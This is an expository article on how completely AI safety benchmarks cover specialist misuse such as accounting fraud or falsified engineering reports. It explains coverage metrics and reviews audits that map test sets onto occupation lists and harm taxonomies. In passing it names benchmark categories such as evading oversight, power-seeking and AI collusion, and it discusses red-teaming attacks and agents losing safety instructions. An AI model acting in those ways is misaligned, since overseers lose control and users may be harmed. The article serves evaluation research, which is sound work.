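# Measuring how completely safety test sets cover misuse in specialist domains

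## What it means for a safety test set to cover a field

A safety test set, or safety benchmark, is a fixed collection of requests and a scoring rule that evaluators use to measure whether an AI model helps people do harm. An evaluator sends each request to the model, judges each response, and reports the unsafe rate, which is the share of requests that the model answered with harmful help. Developers publish these figures in system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. Auditors cite them when advising on deployment, and regulatory frameworks such as the EU's AI Act increasingly rely on them, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*.

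People who read these figures usually want to know about misuse in general, but a test set holds only the requests that somebody thought to include. Coverage is the share of possible misuse that those requests represent. It is hard to measure because, although anyone can count what a test set contains, nobody can list every kind of harmful request that people could send.

Measurement specialists use the term content validity for how well a test's tasks cover the domain the test is meant to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of AI evaluation, distinguishes it from reliability, because a benchmark can return the same score on every run while systematically under-covering its subject. The survey also cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on benchmarks, 27 percent of which relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using material that is easy to get, as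 examples of specialist misuse seldom are.

### How a test set produces a score

Khan and Hadfield-Menell split a benchmark into a set of prompts and a scorer. The scorer includes the judge (the person or model that decides whether a response is harmful), the judge's instructions, the rating scale, and the threshold above which a response counts as unsafe. To see how much each part matters, they ran the prompts of five well-known benchmarks through 13 open-source models, kept one response per model and prompt, and applied all five scorers to the same responses.

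One of the five, ForbiddenQuestions, comes with a scorer that treats almost any answer as unsafe, and it rated 97 percent of responses to the set's own prompts unsafe. For the same responses, StrongREJECT's scorer gave an unsafe rate of about 45 percent, HarmEval's 35 percent, HEx-PHI's 29 percent, and JailbreakBench's, which looks for specific harmful detail, 12 percent. Coverage was identical in all five cases because the requests were the same.

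Across the whole experiment, changing the scorer moved the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099). Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive because it covers only 13 models. Models fine-tuned for a profession were the hardest to rank. One finance model's safety rank ranged over nine places, depending on the combination of prompts and scorer.

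The requests in a test set can be synthetic, written by a person or a model for the test, or in-the-wild, taken from real users' conversations with a deployed model. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a project to build a safety filter for finance, medicine and law, used both kinds. For the synthetic part, GPT-4o wrote harmful requests around each of 2,646 technical terms collected from Wikipedia. The in-the-wild part sampled from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two public logs of chatbot conversations, and used labels from an automatic moderation filter to balance harmful and harmless requests.

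With synthetic requests, an evaluator can choose how many examples of each type to include, so a type that users send once in a million conversations can have fifty requests in the test set. However, synthetic requests don't show how common each type is in real use. In-the-wild data do show this, at least for one platform over one period, but they contain few or no examples of rare types. They also depend on somebody noticing the harm. If a general moderation filter selects the harmful conversations, it will probably miss harmful requests written in unfamiliar jargon.

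### Why specialist fields form a long tail

A request type is a group of harmful requests that an evaluator counts as the same kind. Types might include requests for help with relabelling hazardous waste to escape disposal rules (chemistry), writing the report of a load test that nobody ran (engineering), concealing a loss from auditors (accounting), and leaving side effects out of a drug-trial report (pharmacology). Every profession has many request types, because somebody might want help breaking any of its rules. Few users send requests of any one type.

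Rare types of misuse, known collectively as the long tail, can together make up a large share of all misuse. If 500 types each account for one misuse request in a thousand, together they account for half of all misuse requests, yet dropping any one of them from a test set would hardly change the score.

In WildChat, a log of real conversations, about 0.8 percent of queries involve violence and extremism and about 0.05 percent involve self-harm, according to figures used in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026). Those are broad categories that any reader would recognise, and a narrow professional type of request must usually be far rarer. If it made up one query in 100,000, a log of about a million queries, roughly WildChat's size, would hold ten examples.

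Someone would then have to recognise the ten, and jargon can make that difficult. Choi and colleagues give the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the user is asking how to make assets look safer than they are. To a reader who doesn't know the term, the request looks harmless or makes no sense. Choi and colleagues had domain experts label a test set of 2,275 such examples, and their own filter beat WildGuard, an earlier general-purpose filter, by up to 8.9 percent at classifying requests and 15.3 percent at classifying responses. Their filter was trained on data from the same pipeline as the test set, so the gap probably overstates what specialist training would gain elsewhere. Jargon is still a problem for test sets, because an author who doesn't know a term won't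 write a request that uses it, and a judge who doesn't know it may pass a harmful answer.

Accuracy tests have a similar problem. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts GPT-4's 90th-percentile score on the American bar exam with audits in which such models invented citations for obscure or local jurisdictions.

Test sets for specialist harm are getting broader. *SciHazard* (2026) has 3,000 questions in 12 disciplines, while the five earlier scientific sets in its comparison each cover between three and seven. The 12 include chemistry, pharmacology, economics and law, but not engineering or accounting. The number of questions is a poor guide to breadth, since SafeSci, one of the earlier sets, has 1.75 million questions in seven domains.

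### A denominator that nobody can list

The harm space is the full set of request types against which an evaluator measures coverage. No complete list exists, because professions adopt new rules and tools that each bring new ways to cheat, and some kinds of misuse have not occurred to anyone yet. There is also no natural limit to how finely the types can be divided. An accountant could count "concealing a loss from auditors" as one type or split it by method into twenty.

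In practice, evaluators measure coverage against a list they already have. All five benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell studied take their categories from the usage policies of major AI providers. A developer may use its own policy. For example, the standard safety evaluations in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 test requests in areas that the company's Usage Policy addresses. Other evaluators start from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks. A coverage figure is a percentage of the chosen list, so a harm missing from the list cannot lower it. Statistical methods can estimate the unseen mass, the probability that the next request belongs to a type not yet observed, but they do not identify the missing types.

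Two lists can also use the same category name for different things. Khan and Hadfield-Menell checked this by comparing how different benchmarks rank the same models within one category. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.84 for fraud and deception but 0.29 for privacy. That is well below the average correlation of 0.69 between privacy and the other categories within a single benchmark. They treat this as exploratory evidence, but it is a good reason to distrust a comparison that marks two test sets as both covering "privacy".

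### Three measures of coverage

Suppose an evaluator has settled on a list of request types, the harm space $H$, and let $T$ be the set of types that appear in the test set. For each type $i$ in $H$, let $p_i$ be its share of all actual misuse requests, so that the shares add up to 1, and let $s_i$ be a weight for how much harm one such request could do.

Type coverage is the share of request types in the harm space that the test set contains:

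$$\text{type coverage} = \frac{|T|}{|H|}$$

Frequency-weighted coverage is the share of actual misuse requests that fall into types the test set contains:

$$\text{frequency-weighted coverage} = \sum_{i \in T} p_i$$

Severity-weighted coverage also counts each request in proportion to the harm it could do:

$$\text{severity-weighted coverage} = \frac{\sum_{i \in T} p_i s_i}{\sum_{i \in H} p_i s_i}$$

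An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Four fields have ten request types each. The test set contains nine types from chemistry, six from pharmacology, two from engineering and one from accounting. Accounting produces most of the misuse, and chemistry causes the most harm per request. Within each field, misuse is spread evenly over the ten types.

| Field | Types in harm space | Types in test set | Share of misuse | Severity weight | Misuse in tested types | Share × severity, all types | Share × severity, tested types |
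|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 10 | 9 | 10% | 10 | 9% | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Engineering | 10 | 2 | 20% | 5 | 4% | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Accounting | 10 | 1 | 60% | 1 | 6% | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Pharmacology | 10 | 6 | 10% | 4 | 6% | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Total | 40 | 18 | 100% | | 25% | 3.0 | 1.40 |

Type coverage is 18 out of 40, or 45 percent. Frequency-weighted coverage is 25 percent, because the test set covers accounting least, and most of the misuse happens there. Severity-weighted coverage is 1.40 divided by 3.0, or about 47 percent, because the test set covers chemistry best, and each request there could do the most damage. A developer who reported 47 percent and a critic who reported 25 percent would disagree about what to count, since all three figures are correct.

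The weighted figures depend on numbers that evaluators rarely have. If the single accounting type in the test set made up half of all accounting misuse, frequency-weighted coverage would be 49 percent instead of 25. If the evaluator gave accounting fraud a severity weight of 5 instead of 1, severity-weighted coverage would fall from 47 percent to 30. Such weights are hard to defend. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 36 distinguish levels of severity and that 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. In a small benchmark of their own on adolescent mental health, they took four levels of urgency from a clinical scale and asked experts to convert them into weights. The experts' weights were 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so the harm they assigned rose unevenly from one level to the next.

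Type coverage's main advantage is that it needs no such data, but it depends on how finely the evaluator divides the harm space. Suppose a second evaluator splits each of the ten accounting types into five narrower ones, and the test set's accounting requests all fall into one of the fifty. Type coverage drops from 45 percent to 22.5 percent (18 of 80), even though the test set hasn't changed. If misuse is still spread evenly, frequency-weighted coverage also drops, from 25 percent to about 20, while severity-weighted coverage drops only to 45 percent. Coverage figures from two different taxonomies (trees of categories, from broad fields down to narrow types) can't be compared without first matching up their categories.

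### Coverage, the unsafe rate and difficulty

The unsafe rate describes how a model behaved on the requests in the test set. For types outside it, there is nothing to average. Take the invented test set again, and suppose that a model gives harmful help on 2 percent of requests of every type tested. Tested types make up 25 percent of misuse. If $x$ is the model's unsafe rate on everything else, its rate over all misuse is

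$$0.25 \times 0.02 + 0.75 \times x$$

Since $x$ can be anything from 0 to 1, the test result alone shows only that the overall rate is between 0.5 percent and 75.5 percent.

A model that refuses well in the tested fields may not refuse well in others, because safety scores vary a good deal between domains. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found many perfect scores on misinformation, malicious use and hate speech. The average score was 53.8 percent on unqualified professional advice, such as prescriptive guidance about health or finance, and 24.3 percent on privacy and impersonation. Part of that spread comes from definitions, since the evaluation counts impersonating a public figure as a violation, while a developer may see it as satire. The models are also well over a year old. Even so, an evaluator who tested only the first three domains and assumed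 the other two were similar would have greatly overestimated the models' safety there.

Difficulty is also separate from coverage. A test is difficult if models often fail it. An evaluator can make it more difficult without adding request types, for instance by rewording the requests in the nine chemistry types so that the harmful purpose is harder to spot. This will probably raise the unsafe rate, but it will not change coverage.

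OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes evaluations built from challenging examples in production data. OpenAI created them because its models scored so well on its older standard evaluations that further progress was hard to see. It chose cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and it warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average production traffic. A test like this is useful for comparing one model with the next. But because OpenAI selected the examples for difficulty, their mix reveals little about how much of actual misuse they represent, even though they come from real use.

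Some evaluators correct the unsafe rate for how common each category is. Yu and colleagues multiply a model's failure rate in a category by that category's prevalence in WildChat. Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, refused similar shares of the test requests for sexual content (83 percent) and those involving violence or extremism (85 percent). But sexual requests are more than seven times as common in WildChat, so the estimated frequency of harmful answers is about 1 in 100 queries for sexual content and about 1 in 800 for violence and extremism. Yu and colleagues then multiply this frequency by severity to estimate expected harm. Prevalence and severity are also the two weights in the coverage formulas. The correction makes a test result much easier to interpret, but it cannot help with a category that the test set leaves out, because there is no failure rate to multiply.

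### How often benchmark authors document what they leave out

Readers could allow for gaps in coverage if authors described them, but most authors don't. Of the 210 benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed, 72 (34 percent) explicitly specify risks that they leave uncovered. Yu and colleagues recommend that authors document both the excluded risks and their assumptions about deployment, such as English text only or single messages only. The single-message assumption would apply to 143 of the benchmarks, which test isolated, single-turn exchanges.

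The review also sorted the benchmarks by how well the risk was understood beforehand. Of these, 170 tested well-documented risks with predetermined prompts or triggers, 33 tested for new variants of risks that researchers already anticipated, five covered problems known from other research but neglected in safety testing, and two were designed to find behaviour that nobody had foreseen. This is discouraging for specialist misuse, because much of the long tail consists of request types that nobody outside the profession has written down.

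Yu and colleagues describe these counts as indicative, not exact. They searched major machine-learning, language-processing and AI-ethics venues, plus preprints, for papers that introduce a safety benchmark. They coded the papers in batches until no new patterns appeared, at about 160 papers, then continued to 210 as a check. Their definition of safety also includes fairness, privacy and robustness, so the 34 percent is not specific to misuse test sets, let alone specialist ones.

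Yu and colleagues applied their checklist to AIR 2024, a benchmark whose taxonomy is based on 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. They gave it full marks for comparing its coverage with that of earlier benchmarks and partial marks for documenting what it excludes. AIR 2024 acknowledges that its categories will need periodic updates, but it does not specify which risks might arise outside its source regulations and policies.

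## Audits that map existing test sets onto lists of harms and occupations

Since most authors do not document what their test sets leave out, other researchers have tried to work it out afterwards. They take a list that somebody made for another purpose, such as a database of occupations or a law, and count how many of its entries an existing test set reaches. An audit of this kind has four steps:

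1. Choose a taxonomy to supply the denominator.
2. Assign each test item to one or more places in the taxonomy. Test sets run to thousands of items, so a language model usually does this.
3. Count the places that hold at least one item, and divide by the total number of places.
4. Have people check a sample of the assignments.

A request for help hiding a loss from auditors would go under accountants in a list of occupations and under fraud in a list of harms. Either category would count as covered whether the test set contained one such request or a thousand.

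### Agent benchmarks mapped onto occupations

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, applied these steps to 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser. The benchmarks' 72,342 tasks test whether an agent can do a piece of work, such as fixing a bug or planning a trip, rather than whether it refuses to do harm, so the results are not direct evidence about misuse. But the same method would work on harmful requests, and a list of occupations is an obvious place to start looking for professional misuse.

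The audit compares the benchmarks with the whole US labour market, which it divides into 1,016 occupations. Wang and colleagues built two trees from O\*NET. The first sorts work by domain into 23 job families (such as Business and Financial Operations), then 743 occupations that involve computer use (such as accountants), then 5,806 tasks (such as preparing adjusting journal entries). The second sorts work by skill, using O\*NET's list of work activities. Its three levels have 4, 9 and 41 categories, and "Getting information" is one of the 41.

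GPT-5 read each task's instructions next to a text version of the tree and listed every path the task touched, from the top of the tree to a leaf. To save money, Wang and colleagues sampled the large benchmarks, drawing tasks in batches of five until new batches added almost no coverage. This left 10,288 tasks, including 300 of the 16,833 in the WorkArena benchmark. The method works well for a benchmark whose tasks are similar, but it can miss rare categories in a large one because sampling stops once new categories seldom appear.

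For a set of tasks $E$ and a tree $T$, coverage is

$$c(E,T) = \frac{|\varphi(E)|}{|P(T)|}$$

where $\varphi(E)$ is the set of different paths that the model assigned to the tasks and $P(T)$ is the set of all paths in the tree. This is type coverage, with kinds of work in place of request types.

Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 56.5 percent of the domain tree and 85.4 percent of the skill tree. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to skills being shared across occupations. A task from one narrow job can still involve getting information, analysing data and coordinating with others. Having more tasks did not guarantee broader coverage. GDPval, with 220 tasks, had the highest coverage of any single benchmark on both trees (47.8 percent of domains and 58.5 percent of skills), while WorkArena, with thousands of tasks, covered 26.1 and 22.0 percent.

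Many of the domains that count as covered have very few examples. Most of the benchmarking effort goes to computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6 percent of US employment. Of the 19,179 examples that Wang and colleagues count here, 1.4 percent (about 270) are in management, 0.7 percent (about 130) in architecture and engineering, and 0.3 percent (about 60) in legal work. The total exceeds 10,288, probably because a task that belongs to two domains counts twice. They estimate that 88 percent of management work and about 70 percent of work in the other two fields is digital, so physical labour doesn't explain the shortage. They attribute it to benchmark authors' preference for tasks that are easy to state and check automatically. The same preference would hurt a safety test set's coverage, since it takes an expert to judge whether an answer really helps someone falsify an engineering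 report.

Wang and colleagues first checked the mapping by counting how many tasks GPT-5 could place. It found a valid place for 91.2 percent of tasks in the domain tree and 95.5 percent in the skill tree. People then graded a sample of its assignments as fully correct, fully wrong, missing something, or including something extra. According to the main text, two annotators graded 90 examples, with agreement of 90.9 percent on domains and 89.3 percent on skills. According to an appendix, three graduate students graded 20 examples from each benchmark, with agreement of 92 and 93 percent. Many of the disagreements came from vague tasks such as "Build a music recommendation system", which could belong to media or to computing.

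Agreement of about 90 percent is good enough for estimating the share of effort that goes to each field. It is less reassuring for the coverage figure, because disagreement on a tenth of 10,288 tasks affects about a thousand of them, and one wrong assignment can make an uncovered category count as covered. A missed assignment usually matters less, since another task will often cover the same category. Errors in an audit like this therefore tend to raise the coverage figure.

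### Which level of the tree the percentages count

The formula measures coverage by counting complete paths down to the leaves, but the published percentages appear to count much broader categories. They match 13 of 23 job families (56.5 percent) and 35 of 41 skills (85.4 percent).

The domain figures almost certainly count job families. Wang and colleagues give a domain figure for each of the 43 benchmarks, and every one is a multiple of 1/23, from 4.3 percent (one family) to 47.8 percent (eleven). The match between 56.5 percent and 13 of 23 families could be a coincidence on its own, since 420 of 743 occupations also comes to 56.5 percent.

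The skill figures are less consistent. Forty of the 43 are multiples of 1/41, but the other three (44.4, 33.3 and 22.2 percent) match multiples of 1/9, and there are nine categories one level up. If those three were calculated from the broader categories, TravelPlanner, a test of trip planning, gets 44.4 percent for reaching 4 of 9 broad skills. That puts it just ahead of OfficeBench, a test of office software, which gets 43.9 percent for reaching 18 of 41 narrower skills.

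Job families are so broad that one bookkeeping task is enough to count Business and Financial Operations as covered, even if no task involves budget analysts or any other occupation in the family. Tasks from 13 occupations, or 1.7 percent of the 743, could therefore cover 13 families. The real share of occupations covered is surely higher, but nobody can calculate it from the 56.5 percent of families covered. The Remote Labor Index, a small benchmark with nine tasks in the audit, reached five job families, or 21.7 percent. If each task belonged to one occupation, the benchmark could reach at most nine occupations, or 1.2 percent.

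Finer lists are available. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), a study of which jobs AI might affect, uses a version of O\*NET with 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs. O\*NET also has a layer of intermediate work activities between the 41 broad activities and the individual tasks. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports how many of these intermediate activities a business benchmark covers for each occupation it represents. The benchmark covers 1 of 11 for one occupation and 4 of 13 for another, but both would count as covered if the audit only checked occupations.

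Weighting can also move a coverage figure in the opposite direction. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), researchers wrote tasks for each broad category of skill, marked the occupations whose work those tasks represent, and added up the people employed in them. On this measure, the tasks cover between 70.1 and 95.2 percent of employment in each category. This is calculated like frequency-weighted coverage, but with numbers of workers as the weights. An auditor of misuse would need the number of harmful requests from each occupation, and there is no reason to expect that to match the number of workers.

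Audits that use the same list can still report different coverage because they assign items by different rules. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) maps 452 public benchmarks onto the same 41 O\*NET activities and fills 24 of them (58.5 percent), leaving 17 physical and managerial activities empty. Wang and colleagues filled 35 with about a tenth as many benchmarks, probably because they assigned single tasks rather than whole benchmarks and counted a digital task towards any skill whose description doesn't specify physical work. Assigning whole benchmarks also creates other problems. For example, the 21 benchmarks listed under "Assisting and Caring for Others" include half a dozen versions of MMLU, a set of exam questions, as well as WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons.

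### Benchmark questions mapped onto the EU AI Act

To audit coverage of misuse, an evaluator needs a list of harms. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) takes its list from the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU AI Act. The Code names 13 capabilities (things a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack) and nine propensities (things it tends to do, such as invent facts) relevant to the risks of the most powerful general-purpose models.

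Prandi and colleagues searched the public documents of five large developers for the benchmarks they report, leaving out tests of pure coding or arithmetic. They chose six benchmarks with 194,955 questions in total. Most of the questions test capability, including 115,700 from MMLU. BBQ, a test of social bias, supplies 58,492. The researchers then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label every question with the capabilities and propensities it tests.

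| Questions in the category | Categories |
|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Tendency to hallucinate (104,640), discriminatory bias (56,249), lack of performance reliability (36,258) |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Processing multiple modalities (9,502), tendency to use capabilities harmfully (1,857), lawlessness (1,353) |
| 100 to 999 | Long-horizon planning (851), misalignment with human intent (813), manipulation and deception (642), control of physical systems (277), tool use (191), adaptive learning (169) |
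| 1 to 99 | Offensive cyber capabilities (31), chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities (17), power-seeking (15), self-reasoning (11), autonomy (5) |
| None | Evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, AI research and development, colluding with other AI systems, mis-coordination with other AI systems |

Seventeen of the 22 categories have at least one question, so type coverage is 77 percent. Autonomy, with five questions, counts as much toward that figure as hallucination, with more than 100,000.

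Prandi and colleagues do not report the 77 percent. They instead group the categories into four systemic risks and give "coverage" of 88.2 percent for harmful manipulation, 1.7 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8 percent for cyber offence and 0.4 percent for loss of control. These percentages measure how much of the corpus is about each risk, not how much of each risk the corpus tests. To get the 88.2 percent, they added up the questions in five related categories, counting a question more than once if it had several labels, and divided by the size of the corpus. By this method, a benchmark with one excellent question on every method of manipulation would score close to zero if it also contained enough questions about something else.

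The model also applied its labels loosely. Most of the questions under "processing multiple modalities" only describe a diagram in words, and most of those under "misalignment" come from philosophy exams, as Prandi and colleagues point out. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions written by experts, yet the model marked 1,852 of its 2,500 questions as testing the tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and the same number as testing hallucination. This seems more likely to be a labelling error than a sign of the exam's forward-looking design, as Prandi and colleagues interpret it. Without that exam, the harmful-use category would have about five questions instead of 1,857.

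To check the labels, experts annotated 597 questions. Gemini's agreement with them, corrected for chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities (1 is perfect agreement). But only 30 of the 597 questions came from Humanity's Last Exam. Rare categories are even harder to check this way. The whole corpus has only 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, so a random sample of 597 would most likely contain none. A validation study can therefore find high agreement without testing the labels on the rare types that matter most for the long tail.

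The five empty categories probably are empty in these six benchmarks, since even a fairly careless labeller would have found a few questions if there were many. But the choice of benchmarks explains much of the result. The corpus omits confidential testing by outside groups, and it omits SecureBio, which the paper lists among the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic report. Prandi and colleagues say they meant to measure the evidence developers commonly disclose, not everything that exists. The audit also can't show which kinds of specialist misuse are missing within a category. Help with hiding a loss, mislabelling waste or inventing a load test would all fall under "lawlessness", which already contains many questions.

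### A harm list drawn from laws and company policies

Researchers were auditing safety tests against official documents before the Code of Practice existed. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. It used the AIR 2024 taxonomy, which sorts the risks mentioned in EU, US and Chinese rules and in the policies of nine AI companies into four levels with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories.

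Zeng and colleagues mapped three safety benchmarks of the time onto the level with 45 categories. HarmBench covered 12 of them (27 percent), HEx-PHI 23 (51 percent), and SALAD-Bench, which combines eight earlier sets, 32 (71 percent). None of the three covered unfair market practices, discrimination, or automated decisions such as ruling on a loan application. All three were written to test safety, unlike the benchmarks in the audits above, so the missing categories are gaps in tests of harm.

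The auditors explain that they did not use the finest level because categories that are too narrow are difficult to map accurately. That is sensible, but it means they picked the level partly for convenience, and the result depends on that choice. SALAD-Bench could have reached its 32 categories by covering as few as 32 of the 314 narrow ones, or 10 percent.

They then wrote their own benchmark to fill the gaps. Language models drafted requests for each of the 314 categories and people edited them, which produced 1,873 base requests, about six per category. The other two-thirds of the 5,694 requests in the finished set reword these in an uncommon dialect or with an appeal to authority, so they add no new types of request. The benchmark covers all 314 categories because they wrote it from the list. But laws and company policies mention specialist misuse mostly in broad terms, such as fraud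 or advice in heavily regulated industries.

Like "privacy," the category names "hate" and "political campaigning" mean different things in different benchmarks. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that benchmarks disagree about which models are safest in these two categories, too.

An audit's coverage figure can depend on how thoroughly a benchmark must treat a risk for that risk to count as covered. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) compared 40 benchmarks with ten risks and recorded whether each benchmark treats a risk as a main subject, touches on it, or ignores it. Risks from several agents acting together are a main subject of nine benchmarks, and memory and stored state of seven. Robustness (whether an agent behaves consistently) is a main subject of none, though seven touch on it. Coverage is therefore 90 percent if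 only main subjects count and 100 percent if a passing treatment is enough.

Li and colleagues warn that their benchmark counts overstate the depth of coverage. For example, all nine multi-agent benchmarks run in sandboxes (isolated test environments) and let agents use only a limited set of tools. None of the seven memory benchmarks checks whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it summarises a long history to save space, although this has happened in real use. Direct misuse, where the user asks for harm, is a single category with four benchmarks. One of them, SafePro, takes its tasks from professional work.

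In the audit by Li and colleagues, the first author assigned all the categories, and three language models then checked them for mistakes. No model suggested a change to 99.1 percent of the 450 decisions, which include those for five related works outside the main 40. Li and colleagues say this figure probably overstates reliability, because the models saw the existing answer before giving their own.

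### Comparing the texts of test items

Some researchers avoid choosing a taxonomy by comparing the requests in a test set with one another. They reason that if the requests differ widely, the set probably covers many kinds of misuse.

The simplest measures of variety compare wording. Self-BLEU scores how many short sequences of words a request shares with others in the same set, and a lower score means more variety. Twenty paraphrases of one request can therefore look diverse if they share few of these sequences.

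Embeddings are meant to capture meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector, which works like a set of coordinates. Training puts texts with similar meanings close together. Researchers usually compare two vectors $u$ and $v$ by cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) uses it to compare whole benchmarks. The paper draws equal numbers of questions from two benchmarks, so that a large one has no advantage over a small one, then measures the similarity and repeats the process 1,000 times.

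With the texts laid out as points, a clustering algorithm can sort them into groups. In k-means clustering, the researcher chooses the number of groups, $k$, and the algorithm moves $k$ centres around until each point belongs to the centre nearest to it. To judge the result, researchers often use the silhouette score. For each point $i$ it compares $a(i)$, the average distance to the other points in the same cluster, with $b(i)$, the average distance to the points of the nearest other cluster:

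$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max(a(i),\, b(i))}$$

The average over all points lies between −1 and 1, and higher values mean tighter, better separated clusters.

Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, applied these methods to five open safety datasets: AEGIS 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, AILuminate and one from the company Gretel. They tried two embedding models, two distance measures, and two algorithms for reducing the vectors to two dimensions. The configuration they chose had a silhouette score of 0.470, one of the highest. At that score, a typical request is roughly half as far from the members of its own cluster as from those of the next one, so the clusters are real but far from sharply separated.

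The audit identified six clusters of harm, including hate, self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy and criminal planning. Gretel's requests were concentrated in the privacy cluster and WildGuardMix's around self-harm, so evaluators can't substitute one dataset for another.

The number of clusters is uncertain. The silhouette score peaked at six, but a second standard method pointed to five, and Bennion and colleagues chose six partly because they expected more categories. GPT-4 named the clusters by reading four requests from each and picking labels from the taxonomy of AEGIS 2.0, one of the five datasets under study. The datasets also differ in request length, with a median of over 700 characters in WildGuardMix and Gretel's dataset and between 55 and 136 in the other three. Bennion and colleagues acknowledge that such differences in how the datasets were made may explain part of the pattern.

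With only six clusters, the method could hardly have found specialist misuse. A few dozen requests about falsified drug trials would fall into a larger cluster, probably criminal planning, and that cluster would look much the same without them.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of trying to provoke harmful answers from a model. Of these, 66 report how often the attacks succeed, but only 11 (14.5 percent) measure how diverse the attacks are, eight of them using Self-BLEU. Most of the papers (53) reuse an existing taxonomy of harms, while 19 use none, so readers cannot use categories to tell what those 19 covered. The search dates from June 2025 and included only papers from the main research venues that call their work red teaming, so practice elsewhere may differ.

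### Why spread in an embedding plot is not coverage of harms

A plot of embeddings shows only the requests that somebody wrote, not the full set of possible requests needed to calculate coverage. A missing request type leaves no marked gap, and the blank areas between clusters don't represent untested harms, because their size depends on the algorithm used to project the vectors onto the plot.

Distance between texts is also a poor measure of how much the harms differ. If a test set contained twenty requests for help concealing a loss from auditors, each set in a different business, the points would spread widely because the vocabulary differs, even though the set contains only one type of request. Requests for twenty different kinds of accounting misuse at the same shipping line would probably lie close together. Embeddings can also place harmful and harmless requests side by side. For example,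 a request for instructions on running a load test uses nearly the same words as a request for a report on a load test that nobody ran.

*RedTopic* (2025) describes an earlier attack method, CALM, that rewards variety of words and sentences but still produces requests on a narrow range of topics. RedTopic instead rewards distance between topic embeddings. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) argues that rewarding distance between embeddings does not necessarily produce a variety of risk categories either, so it sets the categories as explicit goals.

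Diversity measures can also understate the range of harms a test set covers. *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (2025) measured the diversity of requests in safety datasets for image generators and found that sexual content was the least diverse category by embedding distance. Tagging the requests by theme, however, revealed many distinct subtopics in that category, from ordinary adult content to non-consensual nudity, which are very different harms.

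Models can respond differently to questions with similar wording. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) measures redundancy between benchmark questions in two ways, from their text and from how they rank a group of models, and each measure finds overlaps that the other misses. The paper aims to shrink benchmarks by removing questions that add little, and comparing text works well for that. But pruning a safety test set by text alone could delete the only example of one kind of fraud if the request differs by a single technical term from a request about another kind.

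## Tests generated from occupations and professional rules

When an audit finds gaps in a test set, evaluators can use the audit's list of categories to plan new requests that fill them. They set a quota for each category, have people or a language model write that many requests, remove near-duplicates, and ask experts to check the rest.

Suppose one category is "concealing a loss from auditors" and its quota is 20 requests. The evaluator first describes which accounting rules the request would break and who might send it, in enough detail to guide the drafting. An accountant under pressure from a manager would word it differently from an owner applying for a loan. A language model then drafts perhaps 40 candidates, unless its safety training makes it refuse. A program converts the drafts into embeddings and deletes any that are too close to another. Accountants review the rest and remove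 requests that nobody in the profession would send. They also remove legitimate requests, since accounting rules permit some ways of spreading a loss over several years. For the requests they keep, they note what a harmful answer would contain so that the judge can check responses against their notes.

Like AIR-BENCH 2024, the finished set includes requests for every category on its list by design, so its real coverage depends on where the list came from and how much of each category those requests represent.

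### Harmful instructions added to ordinary work

One source of categories is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of useful work. It contains 1,320 realistic tasks collected from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. OpenAI, which ran the project, released 220 of the tasks, five per occupation.

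*SafePro* (Zhou, Jangam and colleagues, 2026) uses GDPval to build a misuse test of 275 tasks for AI agents. For 195 of these, a team member added a harmful instruction to a GDPval task and changed as little else as possible. In a task about a reference guide for pharmacy staff, for example, the added instruction was to favour expensive medicines. The team wrote the other 80 tasks from scratch, with drafting help from models such as GPT-5. The harmful part is often one sentence in a long, otherwise legitimate assignment. On average, the task instructions are about eight times as long as those in AgentHarm, an earlier test of agent misuse.

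A second member of the research team checked each task for complexity, clarity, realism and two other requirements, and sent it back to its author until it passed. GDPval's professionals had made the underlying work realistic, but they did not help decide what misuse of it would look like.

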